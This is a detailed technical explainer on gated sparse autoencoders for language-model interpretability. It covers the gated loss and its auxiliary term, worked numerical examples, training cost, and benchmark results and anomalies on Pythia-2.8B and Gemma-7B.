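Integrated gradients fails when a latent's output jumps. When the projection of the gated latent with θ = 1.1 moves from 0 to 0.9, the latent's output rises from 0 to 1.9. The slope is 0 up to a projection of 0.5 and 2 after that, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which leaves out the jump of 1.1. The ordinary ReLU latent with the same cut-off has the same slopes and does output 0.8, so integrated gradients cannot distinguish the two.

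Sam Marks, whose use of integrated gradients on SAEs the paper cites, doubted on the forum that this was a problem. He expected the error to be small as long as the path included enough points close to the jump on both sides. He agreed when another commenter replied that the method misses the jump however closely the points are spaced, because it uses only derivatives and never compares the values on either side.

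The decoder is linear, so changing a latent's activation directly does not involve a jump. The problem arises when a path runs through an encoder, for example when a researcher estimates how a latent in one layer affects the latents of an SAE in the next. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured the resulting error, mostly on TopK SAEs, whose latents also jump from zero to roughly the K-th largest pre-activation when they enter the top K.

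Li set one latent to zero and used a single gradient to predict the change in the next layer's latents. This assumed that the same latents stayed active, but the set of active latents changed in 74% to 89% of cases. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change, the median error was between 0.74 and 0.80 on five pairs of public TopK SAEs. For one of the models, Li tested a pair of ReLU SAEs at the same layers, and the error was 0.075 instead of 0.79. ReLU latents also switch on and off, but they do so at zero, without a jump.

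The gradient predicts the pre-activations well, so Li's repair adds the predicted change to every pre-activation and then reapplies the TopK rule. This cut the median errors on the TopK pairs to between 0.03 and 0.13 and also improved integrated gradients. For a JumpReLU, the equivalent is to compare each predicted pre-activation with its threshold. In the worked example, z goes from 0.1 to 1.9, which is above the threshold of 1.1, so the predicted output is the correct 1.9. Li did not test the repair on JumpReLU or gated SAEs, whose latents each have their own threshold and do not compete for K places.

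The repair made predictions of the latents more accurate but predictions of the language model's behavior less accurate. Li put the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they forecast the model's preference for a verb form that agrees with its subject. The average error was 0.285 with the repair, 0.146 without it, and 0.237 when predicting no change. Latents that switched on or off changed the SAE's output by more than the model's activations changed, and a shift in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. On this one task in a very small model, much of the jump came from the SAE rather than the language model.

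## How can the gate be trained when a step function passes back no gradient?

The gate path ends in a step function. Like L0, this function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train the gate through it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also train the numbers that go into the step function to reconstruct the activation vector by themselves.

### Why the obvious loss fails

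The point of the gated design is to apply the sparsity penalty only to detection. The natural way to do this is to take the baseline loss and move the penalty to the gate's output:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f_gate(x)‖₁

Here f_gate(x) is the vector of ones and zeros that the step function produces. Its L1 norm is the number of ones in it, so the penalty is λ for each open gate, however strongly the latent fires. This is a good training goal because it is almost the L0 penalty that researchers would like to use, and it would cause no shrinkage.

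Gradient descent can't train the gate through the step function, because changing the gate's parameters doesn't change the loss until the gate opens or closes. Suppose an SAE has one latent, a dictionary direction of 1, no offset and λ = 1. The gate weight is 1, b_gate is −0.5, the magnitude weight is 1 and b_mag is 0. For the input x = 2, the gate pre-activation is 1.5, so the gate is open and the magnitude path gives 2. The output is correct, so the loss is just the penalty of 1 for the active latent. If b_gate moves to −0.51, the pre-activation falls to 1.49, but the gate stays open and the loss is still 1. The loss changes only when b_gate reaches −2, where the gate closes, the output becomes 0 and the squared error raises the loss to 4.

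Under this loss, b_gate would therefore keep its initial value throughout training. The penalty would have zero gradient with respect to every parameter, so λ would have no effect and nothing in training would make the SAE sparse. The rows of W_gate would still receive gradient from the reconstruction error, because the magnitude path shares them, but this would only train them to measure how strongly each feature is active.

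### The three terms of the gated loss

A gate is open exactly when its pre-activation is positive, which is also exactly when the ReLU of the pre-activation is above zero. Unlike the step function, ReLU has a usable slope there. Writing π for the vector of gate pre-activations, the loss that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use is

L_gated = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The first term is the main reconstruction error, measured on the SAE's real output. It includes no penalty on the size of the activations.

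The second term, λ times the sum of the positive gate pre-activations, pushes every open gate towards closing. If the loss had only these two terms, training would fail again, because only this penalty would have a gradient for b_gate. That gradient can only lower b_gate, so the gates would close until the SAE output nothing except its offset b_dec.

An SAE could also keep all its gates slightly open with almost no penalty. In the example, shrinking the gate weight to 0.001 and b_gate to −0.0005 reduces the pre-activation to 0.0015, so the gate is still open. If exp(r_mag) grows to 1,000, the output is still 2, but the penalty drops from 1.5 to 0.0015.

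The third term, the auxiliary loss, prevents both failures. It feeds ReLU(π) to the decoder in place of the latent activations and measures how far the result is from x. Closing a useful gate or shrinking the pre-activations makes this reconstruction worse. The dictionary directions can't grow to compensate for smaller pre-activations because their length is fixed at one. With the pre-activation of 0.0015, the auxiliary error would be about 3.99, far more than the 1.5 reduction in the penalty.

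The auxiliary loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder. In code, a "stop gradient" instruction makes the training software use the decoder's current values without adjusting them in response to this loss, so no second copy is needed in memory. The L1 penalty shrinks the gate's estimates, and a decoder that learned to reconstruct from them would partly adapt to the shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs trained without the freeze did somewhat worse.

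Apart from the frozen decoder, the second and third terms are the baseline SAE's loss, applied to an ordinary ReLU encoder with the gate's weights. A gated SAE in training thus contains a baseline encoder, which learns what to detect, and only the first term is new. Sam Marks suggested this reading in the Alignment Forum discussion of the post by Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

### The example under the gated loss

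The table shows both losses for x = 2 as b_gate varies, with everything else as before.

| b_gate | Gate pre-activation | Output | Obvious loss | Main error | Penalty | Auxiliary error | Gated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

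As b_gate decreases, the obvious loss stays constant until the gate closes, but the gated loss has a minimum at b_gate = −0.5. There, the penalty's slope with respect to the pre-activation is 1 and the auxiliary error's is −2(2 − 1.5) = −1, so they cancel.

The gate's estimate of the latent's value is 1.5, the same shrunken value that a baseline SAE would learn to output. The gated SAE uses this estimate only to determine that the gate is open, and outputs the magnitude path's value of 2. With the same settings, the gate's estimate at x = 10 is 9.5 and the output is 10. At x = 0.4 the gate is closed and the output is 0, as in the baseline SAE. The penalty of λ = 1 sets a cut-off at 0.5 but does not reduce the output for inputs above it.

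### Which parameters each term trains

Since the two paths share their rows, a gated SAE has six sets of parameters.

| Parameter | Main error | Penalty | Auxiliary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_gate (shared rows) | yes, through the magnitude path | yes | yes |
| b_gate | no | yes | yes |
| r_mag | yes | no | no |
| b_mag | yes | no | no |
| W_dec (dictionary) | yes | no | no |
| b_dec (offset) | yes | yes, through the encoder | yes, through the encoder |

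All three terms, including the L1 penalty, send gradients to the shared rows. In the one-latent example they don't conflict, since the main error is already zero at the values that suit the gate. In an SAE with overlapping latents, the best row for the gate's shrunken estimates may differ from the best row for accurate magnitudes, and training has to compromise between them. The magnitude path can correct the scale and the starting point with r_mag and b_mag, but it can't change the row's direction.

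Under the baseline loss, two dictionary directions whose features often occur together can lower the L1 penalty by turning towards each other. Only the main error trains the dictionary of a gated SAE, so the penalty no longer rewards this directly. The penalty still affects the dictionary indirectly, because it influences which inputs activate each latent, and each direction learns only from the inputs that activate its latent.

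The last row of the table comes from the pseudo-code in the gated SAE paper. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that the frozen copy keeps the auxiliary gradient away from both W_dec and b_dec. In the pseudo-code, this is true of the b_dec that the decoder adds at the end. But the encoder also subtracts b_dec from x before computing the gate pre-activations, without a stop-gradient, so b_dec still receives a gradient from both the penalty and the auxiliary error. In the example, raising b_dec to 0.1 would lower the gate pre-activation to 1.4 and reduce the penalty by 0.1.

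This leak vanishes once the gate biases have settled. For each latent, the entire gradient of b_gate is the average slope of the two terms with respect to the gate pre-activation, and that average is zero once the bias has settled. The gradient that leaks into b_dec is the negative sum of these averages, each multiplied by its latent's gate row, so it is zero too. During training the leak could still shift b_dec, and code that follows the description strictly would need one more stop-gradient instruction.

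A latent whose gate is closed on every input gets no gradient from any of the three loss terms. Its activation is zero, so the main error passes no gradient to its parameters, and ReLU(π) is constant at zero, so the other two terms pass none either. Gated SAEs can therefore have dead latents for the same reason as baseline SAEs, and the original recipe needs resampling to revive them.

### What the auxiliary loss costs

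A baseline training step does two large matrix multiplications, one by the encoder matrix and one by the decoder matrix. A gated step does three, because it multiplies by the decoder matrix twice, once for each reconstruction. The two paths share the encoder matrix, so the step still multiplies by it only once. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, grows in about the same proportion, so each training step needs about 50% more computation.

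A baseline SAE with 131,072 latents on the MLP output of Gemma-7B takes about 805 million multiplications to encode and decode one activation vector, while a gated SAE of the same size takes 1.2 billion. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on this model for 300,000 steps with batches of 4,096 vectors, or about 1.2 billion vectors, and found that the loss levelled off after just over a billion tokens.

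The total training time usually grows by much less than 50%, because in the researchers' experience much of it is spent generating activation vectors with the language model or reading them from disk. If this takes 80% of the time, for example, and the SAE's own computation takes 20%, increasing that computation by half makes training only 10% longer. The extra computation is needed only during training, because a finished gated SAE decodes each vector only once.

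The researchers did not rely on this saving in their comparisons. Because a baseline SAE takes less compute per training step, they gave most baselines 196,608 latents, 50% more than the 131,072 in most gated SAEs.

### Does the auxiliary loss train the gate for the wrong task?

On the forum, Marks wrote that the auxiliary term puzzled him. The gate is supposed to determine which latents are active, so he didn't see why its pre-activations should also have to reconstruct x well. He guessed that without the term, the pre-activations might all become extremely small but still positive, and he called the term "a pretty unprincipled way" to prevent that.

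Rohin Shah replied that without an auxiliary loss, the gate would get gradient only from the sparsity penalty, and the easiest way to reduce that penalty is to turn every latent off. He added that the obvious loss could have worked unchanged with a smooth gate, such as a sigmoid. The problem with a smooth gate is that its size would affect the activations.

Marks accepted that the gate needs some reconstruction term that lets gradients through, but he was a little dissatisfied with this one because it optimises something nobody especially wants. Senthooran Rajamanoharan largely agreed. He and his colleagues trained the gate on the same task as baseline SAEs, reconstruction under an L1 penalty, because it teaches an encoder to detect features reasonably well, even though it shrinks their values. He said that better auxiliary tasks, or completely different losses, might well exist.

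In the one-latent example, the gate's auxiliary task understates the benefit of switching the latent on. When a feature has strength a, switching the latent on reduces the squared error of the SAE's real output by a², but it reduces the sum of the gate's two loss terms by only (a − λ/2)².

| Strength a, with λ = 1 | Error removed from the real output | Net benefit in the gate's terms |
|---|---|---|
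| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 90.25 |

Some gap is intended, because a sparsity penalty is supposed to penalize switching a latent on. But this penalty grows with the latent's strength, from 0.35 to 1.75 to 9.75, whereas a fixed penalty would be the same at every strength. A single latent still opens at the right side of its cut-off. When several overlapping latents could explain the same input, the gate may select the combination with the smallest sum of activations, which isn't always the one with the fewest latents. The gated loss therefore removes L1's effect on the reported strengths but leaves some of its effect on which latents are chosen.

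### Is the step function necessary?

The commenter jacob_drori, who proposed replacing the step function with a learned factor for each latent, also suggested a loss with three terms: a penalty on the encoder's output, the reconstruction error when that output passes through a copy of the decoder, and the reconstruction error when the output is first multiplied by the factors. He thought this was exactly the gated loss. If so, the gains might not depend on gating at all.

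The loss has the same form, but the model it trains is more limited. A single factor can't undo a constant subtraction, which is also the problem with Wright and Sharkey's repair. In the example, adding 0.5 to the ReLU encoder's output would correct it for every input above the cut-off, but a latent that always added 0.5 would never be off. The shift has to apply only when the latent is on, and the step function determines when that is.

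Shah replied that the proposal seemed less expressive than a baseline SAE with a learned factor and a learned shift, which the researchers had already tested and found worse than the gated SAE.

### Weighting the penalty by decoder length

Training with the original loss requires keeping every dictionary direction at a length of one and resampling dead latents. In *Jumping Ahead*, several of the same researchers trained gated SAEs with a modified loss that requires neither.

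The modified penalty multiplies each positive gate pre-activation by the length of the latent's dictionary direction before adding them up:

λ · (ReLU(π₁)‖d₁‖ + ReLU(π₂)‖d₂‖ + … + ReLU(π_M)‖d_M‖)

Conerly and colleagues introduced this weighting for ordinary SAEs so that the lengths could vary. *Jumping Ahead* calls it the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty, or RI-L1.

The auxiliary loss is still necessary with the weighting, because a gated SAE can shrink its gate pre-activations and let r_mag grow without changing the decoder. That would lower the RI-L1 penalty just as it lowers the original one, and only the auxiliary error prevents it. The new version therefore still decodes each vector twice during training.

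It does unfreeze the decoder in the auxiliary term, and the example suggests why. The penalty now includes the length of the direction, so its gradient shortens the direction. The main error would counteract this only until r_mag had grown enough to compensate. A frozen auxiliary term sends the decoder no gradient, so the direction could keep getting shorter while the gate pre-activation grew. When the auxiliary error also trains the decoder, its gradient lengthens the direction again. The two gradients balance when the pre-activation times the length equals 1.5, the same shrunken estimate as before.

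This gives up part of the original idea, since the L1 penalty now acts directly on the dictionary. Even so, the two versions had a similar trade-off between sparsity and fidelity on Gemma 2 9B, a later open model from Google. The researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens, using activations from three layers. The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that unfreezing the decoder hurts, which came from a one-layer model with the original penalty. The newer version changed both the penalty and the freeze, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

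Even with resampling, about 40% of the latents at layer 20 were dead under the original loss, meaning they fired on fewer than one token in 10 million. The researchers no longer needed resampling to avoid dead latents when they used the RI-L1 loss.

Two other changes to the recipe can't explain this difference, because the researchers applied them to both versions. They started the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, so each latent initially detected the direction it wrote. They also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps, so latents had time to become useful before the full penalty applied. Only the RI-L1 version started with dictionary directions of length 0.1 and let them grow, so the shorter starting length may have contributed to the difference, along with the new penalty and the unfrozen decoder.

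## How much did gating improve SAEs on Pythia and Gemma models?

At most of the sites Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested, a gated SAE needed about half as many active latents as a baseline SAE to recover the same share of the language model's loss. The advantage was much larger at some sites, but many of the baseline SAEs there had trained badly. At one or two sites, any advantage was hard to find.

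### The benchmark

The tests covered three language models. The smallest, GELU-1L, is a one-layer model by co-author Neel Nanda, and SAEs on its MLP neurons allow the closest comparison with Anthropic's 2023 work. The tests on the two much larger models covered layers 4, 12, 16, 20 and 28 of Pythia-2.8B and layers 6, 13, 20 and 27 of Gemma-7B.

At each of these nine layers, the researchers trained SAEs on the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. Attention moves information from one token to another, and they read its output just before the final matrix multiplication. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Including the neurons of GELU-1L, they trained SAEs at 28 sites.

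They trained several SAEs of each design at every site, with different values of λ, and measured L0 and loss recovered on more than a million tokens held out from training. Training one SAE took from about 7 hours on GELU-1L to 47 hours at layer 27 of Gemma-7B.

The baselines had 50% more latents than the gated SAEs, to keep the computation equal. At most sites, the baselines had 196,608 latents and the gated SAEs had 131,072. For most runs on Pythia's residual stream, the widths were 49,152 and 32,768, because many latents had died in early runs there. An appendix to the paper swaps the two widths, which would give the gated SAEs both more computation and more latents, and the conference version repeats the error. The results tables list the larger width for the baselines, and one of the authors confirmed this in the Alignment Forum discussion.

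That version also compares the designs at equal width on GELU-1L. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a wider gap in this comparison, which they expected because an SAE with more latents usually reconstructs better.

### Half as many active latents

The published tables list L0 and loss recovered for individual runs on Pythia and Gemma. Each pair below matches a baseline run with a gated run that recovered almost the same share of the loss. In every pair, at least 88% of the latents in each SAE were still in use.

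| Site | Baseline L0 | Loss recovered | Gated L0 | Loss recovered | Gated L0 as share of baseline L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 12.3 | 97.14% | 44% |
| Gemma-7B, MLP, layer 20 | 56.8 | 87.23% | 24.4 | 87.81% | 43% |
| Gemma-7B, attention, layer 20 | 32.6 | 85.95% | 14.8 | 85.85% | 45% |
| Gemma-7B, attention, layer 6 | 54.6 | 85.42% | 16.4 | 85.54% | 30% |
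| Pythia-2.8B, MLP, layer 16 | 79.8 | 78.44% | 38.3 | 78.41% | 48% |
| Pythia-2.8B, attention, layer 4 | 62.1 | 90.96% | 24.7 | 90.94% | 40% |
| Pythia-2.8B, residual stream, layer 4 | 28.1 | 98.67% | 16.2 | 98.83% | 58% |

In the first row, the baseline SAE describes the average activation vector with about 28 latents and the gated SAE does equally well with about 12.

The reduction in active features varies from site to site. On the MLP output of Pythia's layer 4, a baseline SAE with an L0 of 20.0 recovered 86.4% of the loss and a gated SAE with an L0 of 15.8 recovered 87.1%, so gating reduced the number of active features by only about a fifth. The paper is right to limit its claim of "half as many" to typical training settings in the abstract and to "many sites" in the conclusion.

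On Pythia, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a Pareto improvement at all 15 sites, and a gated SAE had the highest loss recovered at each site.

### How much shrinkage remained

In the first pair, the relative reconstruction bias γ was 0.879 for the baseline and 0.997 for the gated SAE. Multiplying the baseline's outputs by about 1.14 would therefore minimize their error, while the gated SAE's outputs are already almost the right size. In the Pythia MLP pair, γ was 0.919 for the baseline and 0.993 for the gated SAE.

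In baseline SAEs, shrinkage grows with the sparsity penalty. On the residual stream of Gemma's layer 20, γ was 0.879 for a baseline SAE with an L0 of 27.8 and 0.773 for one with an L0 of 10.4. For gated SAEs at the same site, γ stayed between 0.997 and 1.04 at every L0. The plots for GELU-1L show the same difference between the two designs.

The baselines' shrinkage also depended on the site. On Pythia it was worst at the attention outputs, where γ was between 0.75 and 0.93, apart from one SAE that hardly ever fired. γ was between 0.88 and 0.99 at the MLP outputs and between 0.92 and 1.02 on the residual stream. All 54 gated SAEs in the Pythia tables had a γ between 0.985 and 1.012. The conference version also plots γ, but the caption names Pythia while the panels have the layer numbers used for Gemma. The Pythia tables support the claim whichever model the plot shows.

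On Gemma, a few gated SAEs with a very small λ had a γ far from 1. One at layer 6 had a γ of 2.56, which means its outputs were much too large. A baseline SAE at layer 20 had a γ of 2.18. The L1 penalty pushes activations down, so it can't have directly caused these values. Something else probably went wrong in training.

### Dead latents in the baselines

The largest gaps between gated and baseline SAEs are the least reliable. On the residual stream of Gemma's layer 27, a baseline with an L0 of 27.6 recovered 47% of the loss, and a gated SAE with an L0 of 25.9 recovered 85%. But only about 3,300 of the baseline's 196,608 latents (1.7%) were alive, compared with about 42,000 in the gated SAE. All six baselines at this site had between 1% and 3% of their latents alive, so the comparison is mostly between a tiny dictionary and a large one.

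Layer 6 has a milder version of the problem. On the residual stream, a gated SAE recovered 97.8% of the loss with 4.3 active latents, while a baseline used 25.4, about six times as many, to recover 97.9%. But the gated SAE kept 97.5% of its latents alive, and none of the nine baselines at this site kept more than 39%. One of the authors wrote on the forum that the Gemma SAEs had little feature death outside layer 27, which is true of most of the gated SAEs but not of the residual-stream baselines.

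The gated and baseline SAEs had different training settings, so gating itself may not be what kept latents alive. If it was, that would be a real advantage of the design. The researchers searched for the best baseline learning rate on GELU-1L, settled on 0.0003, and used that value for all gated SAEs. On Pythia and Gemma, they had rescaled the baselines' reconstruction loss, so they raised the baselines' learning rate to 0.001 or 0.00075. They noticed no difference in the frontier between these two values and did not search further.

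Anthropic's researchers had found more dead latents at higher learning rates, and the Gemma tables show weak evidence of the same pattern. Among 14 pairs of baselines with the same site and λ but different learning rates, the lower rate left more latents alive in 10. The gated SAEs used a lower rate than either baseline, which may partly explain why more of their latents stayed alive.

The baselines' 50% larger dictionaries did not always help them. On the residual stream of Pythia's layer 16, three baselines had 196,608 latents each, but at most 9.9% of them (about 19,500) survived. In a baseline with only 49,152 latents, 68% (about 33,600) survived, so it had more usable latents despite being a quarter of the size.

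Dead latents also make single runs unreliable. Two gated SAEs on Gemma's layer 13 with the same listed settings had L0 values of 96.8 and 146.1, and about a third of the latents in each were dead. Three gated SAEs at layer 20 with the same settings and almost no dead latents had L0 values of 28.0, 28.5 and 29.3, and their loss recovered differed by less than a tenth of a point.

Gated SAEs also did better at sites where both designs trained well. On the residual stream of Gemma's layer 13, a baseline with 98.7% of its latents alive recovered 97.7% of the loss with 17.5 active latents, while a gated SAE with 98.2% alive recovered 98.3% of the loss with 5.4 active latents. The seven pairs in the table above also have few dead latents, so the estimate that gated SAEs need about half as many active latents doesn't depend on baselines that trained poorly.

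### Sites that do not fit the pattern

The main text claims a Pareto improvement "at all sites tested". An appendix is more cautious about Gemma and reports that gated SAEs won at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites. It doesn't name the exception, but the tables suggest the MLP output of layer 27:

| Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.2 | 86.3% | 0.6% |
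| Baseline | 20.5 | 95.1% | 1.7% |
| Gated | 20.3 | 94.1% | 5.8% |
| Gated | 23.1 | 96.0% | 6.1% |
| Gated | 59.3 | 99.1% | 3.9% |

At an L0 of about 20, the baseline is slightly ahead. The gated SAE with an L0 of 23.1 recovered more of the loss than any baseline at this site, but it used slightly more active latents than the best baseline. Both kinds of SAE had so few live latents here that the site is poor evidence for either.

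At the attention output of layer 27, every SAE recovered more than 100% of the loss, meaning that the language model predicted the text better with the SAE's output than with its own activations. One baseline had an L0 that rounds to 0.0, so it output almost nothing except the fixed offset b_dec, and it still scored 121%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the text they used was not identical to Gemma's original training data. On that text, replacing this attention output with its average lowered the model's loss.

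A higher score is therefore no longer better at this site, since a perfect SAE would still score 100%. The three baselines scored between 121% and 127%, and the three gated SAEs scored between 100.4% and 105.7%. So the gated SAEs changed the model's loss less, although they look worse on the plot to a reader who assumes that higher is better.

The gated frontier is also not above the baseline's everywhere. On the attention output of layer 20, a baseline SAE with an L0 of 148.6 recovered 95.0%, slightly more than the 94.7% of a gated SAE with an L0 of 178.0. The difference in the model's loss was only 0.0001, so it hardly matters. Four gated runs on Gemma also have a negative L0 in the tables. An average count can't be negative, so those rows can't be used as evidence.

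The conference version has the same Gemma results as the preprint, including the anomalies. It also keeps both the claim about all sites and the exception in the appendix, and its abstract still gives the saving in firing features as half.

### Could pruning close the gap?

A latent that fires at 0.01 adds one to L0, just like one that fires at 10, but contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction. Baseline SAEs tend to have many of these faint activations. Gated SAEs usually avoid them because their activations jump at the threshold.

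Setting a trained baseline SAE's faint activations to zero would take little compute and no retraining. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that this might close part of the gap with gated SAEs, but they don't report testing it. They also consider it unclear how faint activations affect interpretability.

To match the gated SAE in the paired runs, pruning would have to remove 15.5 of the baseline's 27.8 active latents (56%) on the residual stream of Gemma's layer 20, and 41.5 of 79.8 (52%) on the MLP output of Pythia's layer 16, without lowering the loss recovered. It seems unlikely that more than half of the active latents contribute nothing, but removing fewer could still narrow the gap, so that the gated SAE uses, say, two-thirds as many active latents as the baseline instead of half. Pruning would also leave the remaining activations as shrunken as before.

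### What loss recovered leaves out

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who soon afterwards published a paper on TopK SAEs, objected on the forum to the scale. In his experiments, replacing the activations with zeros completely destroyed the model's predictions, so almost anything looks good by comparison. He guessed that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on such a scale, though it can do only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can.

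The Gemma tables bear him out. The gated SAEs in the first three pairs above all come from layer 20, and their ranking reverses when one looks at how much each raises the model's loss:

| Gated SAE at layer 20 | Loss recovered | Loss added by zeros | Loss added by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, L0 12.3 | 97.1% | 17.05 | 0.487 |
| MLP, L0 24.4 | 87.8% | 0.146 | 0.018 |
| Attention, L0 14.8 | 85.9% | 0.030 | 0.004 |

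The loss is measured in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. An increase of 0.487 nats means that the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, about 61% of the probability it gave before. Deleting the layer's MLP output entirely would increase the loss by 0.146 nats, so an SAE that "recovers 97%" of the loss on the residual stream increases it more than three times as much.

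Measuring loss recovered against zero ablation also inflates the scores of SAEs that do almost nothing. A baseline SAE on the MLP output of Gemma's layer 6 had an L0 of 0.2, so it had no active features on at least 80% of tokens, yet it recovered 42% of the loss. Most of that score must come from its fixed offset.

One author agreed that zeros are a "pretty sketchy" reference point and preferred the average activation, which would give an SAE with no active features a score near zero. Another explained that they had kept zeros mainly for continuity with Anthropic's work. Gao suggested measuring the damage by how much less compute it would take to train a model from scratch that predicts as badly as this one does with the SAE in place. The second author thought this would take a lot of compute, because it requires data on smaller models, and doubted that the numbers would be comparable between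 sites. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute to train and often exist already, and that any measure of reconstruction is hard to compare between sites because they hold different information. The author then withdrew the point about sites.

Switching to added loss, or using the average activation as the reference point, doesn't change which design performs better at a given site. The clean loss and the loss with zeros are the same for both designs there, so either switch only relabels the vertical axis. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make this argument in an appendix to the conference version, where they also note that their later work, *Jumping Ahead*, reports added loss when it compares gated SAEs with newer designs.

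The gap between gated and baseline SAEs looks larger when measured as added loss in nats than as a percentage of loss recovered. On the residual stream of Gemma's layer 20, at an L0 of about 28, the baseline recovered 97.2% of the loss and a gated SAE recovered 98.5%. The baseline added 0.49 nats to the model's loss, while the gated SAE added 0.25, about half as much.

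## Does the gain come only from removing shrinkage?

On GELU-1L, correcting the shrinkage of baseline SAEs closed only a small part of their gap with gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute the rest to better encoder and decoder directions. Their evidence for better decoder directions is fairly weak, because the best baseline dictionary they found was about as good as the best gated one.

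### Correcting a frozen baseline

To isolate shrinkage, the researchers trained baseline SAEs on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L and froze all their weights. They then learned two new numbers for each latent, a factor and a shift, which affect only how strongly it fires. If p is the projection of the shifted activation vector onto the latent's encoder row, the baseline latent outputs ReLU(p + b_enc), and the corrected one outputs

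1[p + b_enc > 0] · ReLU(exp(r_mag) · p + b_mag)

The frozen bias b_enc still determines whether a latent fires, so the correction cannot switch on new latents, and L0 stays the same or falls slightly.

In the one-latent example with λ = 1, the baseline has b_enc = −0.5 and outputs 0.5 when the true value is 1, and 9.5 when it is 10. Setting r_mag and b_mag to 0 corrects both outputs exactly. Wright and Sharkey's repair multiplies by a factor but doesn't add a shift, so it can't correct both exactly.

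The corrected SAE has the same architecture as a gated SAE with shared rows, so it is also a JumpReLU SAE. In the example its threshold is 0.5. Gated SAEs might do better because their magnitudes are unbiased or because a JumpReLU is more flexible than a ReLU. The corrected SAE has both advantages, so the experiment tests both explanations at once. The corrected SAE no longer had any shrinkage, but it was only slightly better than the uncorrected baseline and still much worse than gated SAEs with the same number of latents.

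The remaining gap must come from the parts of the baseline that the correction didn't change. Rajamanoharan and colleagues emphasise the encoder and decoder directions, but the correction also left the firing thresholds and any dead latents unchanged, and this test can't separate their effects.

Gao and colleagues found something similar with a more flexible correction. They kept the dictionary and the active latents fixed, then chose the latents' values on each input to give the lowest possible squared error. This refitting improved both the reconstructions and the language model's predictions, but closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs.

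### Changing one part of the gated SAE at a time

If the L1 penalty also harms the directions, it matters which weights the penalty can influence. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained three variants of the gated SAE on the same GELU-1L neurons and compared their frontiers with that of the original gated SAE.

| Change | Weights the L1 penalty can influence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gate path, including the shared rows | (reference) |
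| Auxiliary loss also trains the decoder | Gate path and dictionary | Worse |
| No r_mag | Gate path, including the shared rows | Slightly worse |
| Separate encoder matrices | Gate path only | Slightly worse |

In the first variant, the dictionary also learns from the gate's shrunken estimates, and performance drops. The researchers take this as evidence that L1 should influence only the weights that detect active latents. This may hold only for the original loss, since the later loss, which weights the penalty by decoder length, did about as well when the dictionary learned from those estimates.

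By the same principle, separate encoder matrices should have worked best, because they keep the penalty off every weight that estimates magnitudes, but they did slightly worse. On this model, keeping the penalty off the dictionary evidently helped, but also keeping it off the encoder rows of the magnitude path did not.

Without r_mag, the factor exp(r_mag) is 1, so the gate and magnitude pre-activations can differ only by a constant. In the one-latent example a constant is enough, because the penalty subtracts λ/2 from every value above the cut-off. This may explain why removing r_mag hurt performance so little. The researchers write that r_mag contributes "somewhat (but not critically)", which does not fit their conclusion that every key part of the method was necessary for strong performance. None of the three variants removed the step function or the auxiliary loss.

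### Comparing dictionaries without their encoders

To compare the dictionaries alone, co-author Lewis Smith discarded the encoders and used a stronger algorithm, gradient pursuit, to find the strengths. For a target of, say, 30 active latents, it works as follows:

1. Start with no active latents, so the whole activation vector is still unexplained. The unexplained part is called the residual.
2. Add the latent whose dictionary direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
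3. Adjust the strengths of all the latents chosen so far with one gradient step that reduces the squared error, without letting any strength become negative.
4. Recompute the residual and return to step 2 until 30 latents are active.

Suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, or (2.6, 0.8). An encoder whose rows equal these directions, with no bias, gives strengths of 2.6 and 2.2 instead of 2 and 1, because each latent also picks up part of the other feature. The squared error is 2.66. Gradient pursuit first gives the first latent a strength of 2.6, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.8). It then adds the second latent with a strength of 0.64, which reduces the squared error to 0.23.

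Gradient pursuit is based on an older algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, which solves for the best strengths at every step and would find exactly 2 and 1. Gradient pursuit approximates that solution using only matrix multiplications, which made it easier to run on Google's AI chips. A trained encoder can also reduce the error from overlap by changing the directions of its rows and lowering its biases, but it must use the same rows and biases for every input.

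Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best set of latents, but Smith treated the result as a practical upper bound on what an encoder could achieve. Because the target number of latents is a setting of the algorithm, one dictionary is enough to plot a whole frontier.

Gated dictionaries recovered slightly more of the loss than baseline ones at most target sparsities, but the best dictionaries of each type were comparable. The best baseline dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99. The best gated dictionary came from a much sparser SAE, whose L0 the paper gives as about 20 in the text and about 30 in a figure caption.

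Sparse baseline SAEs had worse dictionaries than dense ones, even when gradient pursuit used only a few latents. For a target L0 of 10, a dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of about 100 worked better than one from an SAE trained to an L0 of 10. The authors suggest this could be an artifact because baseline SAEs have many faint activations that inflate their L0.

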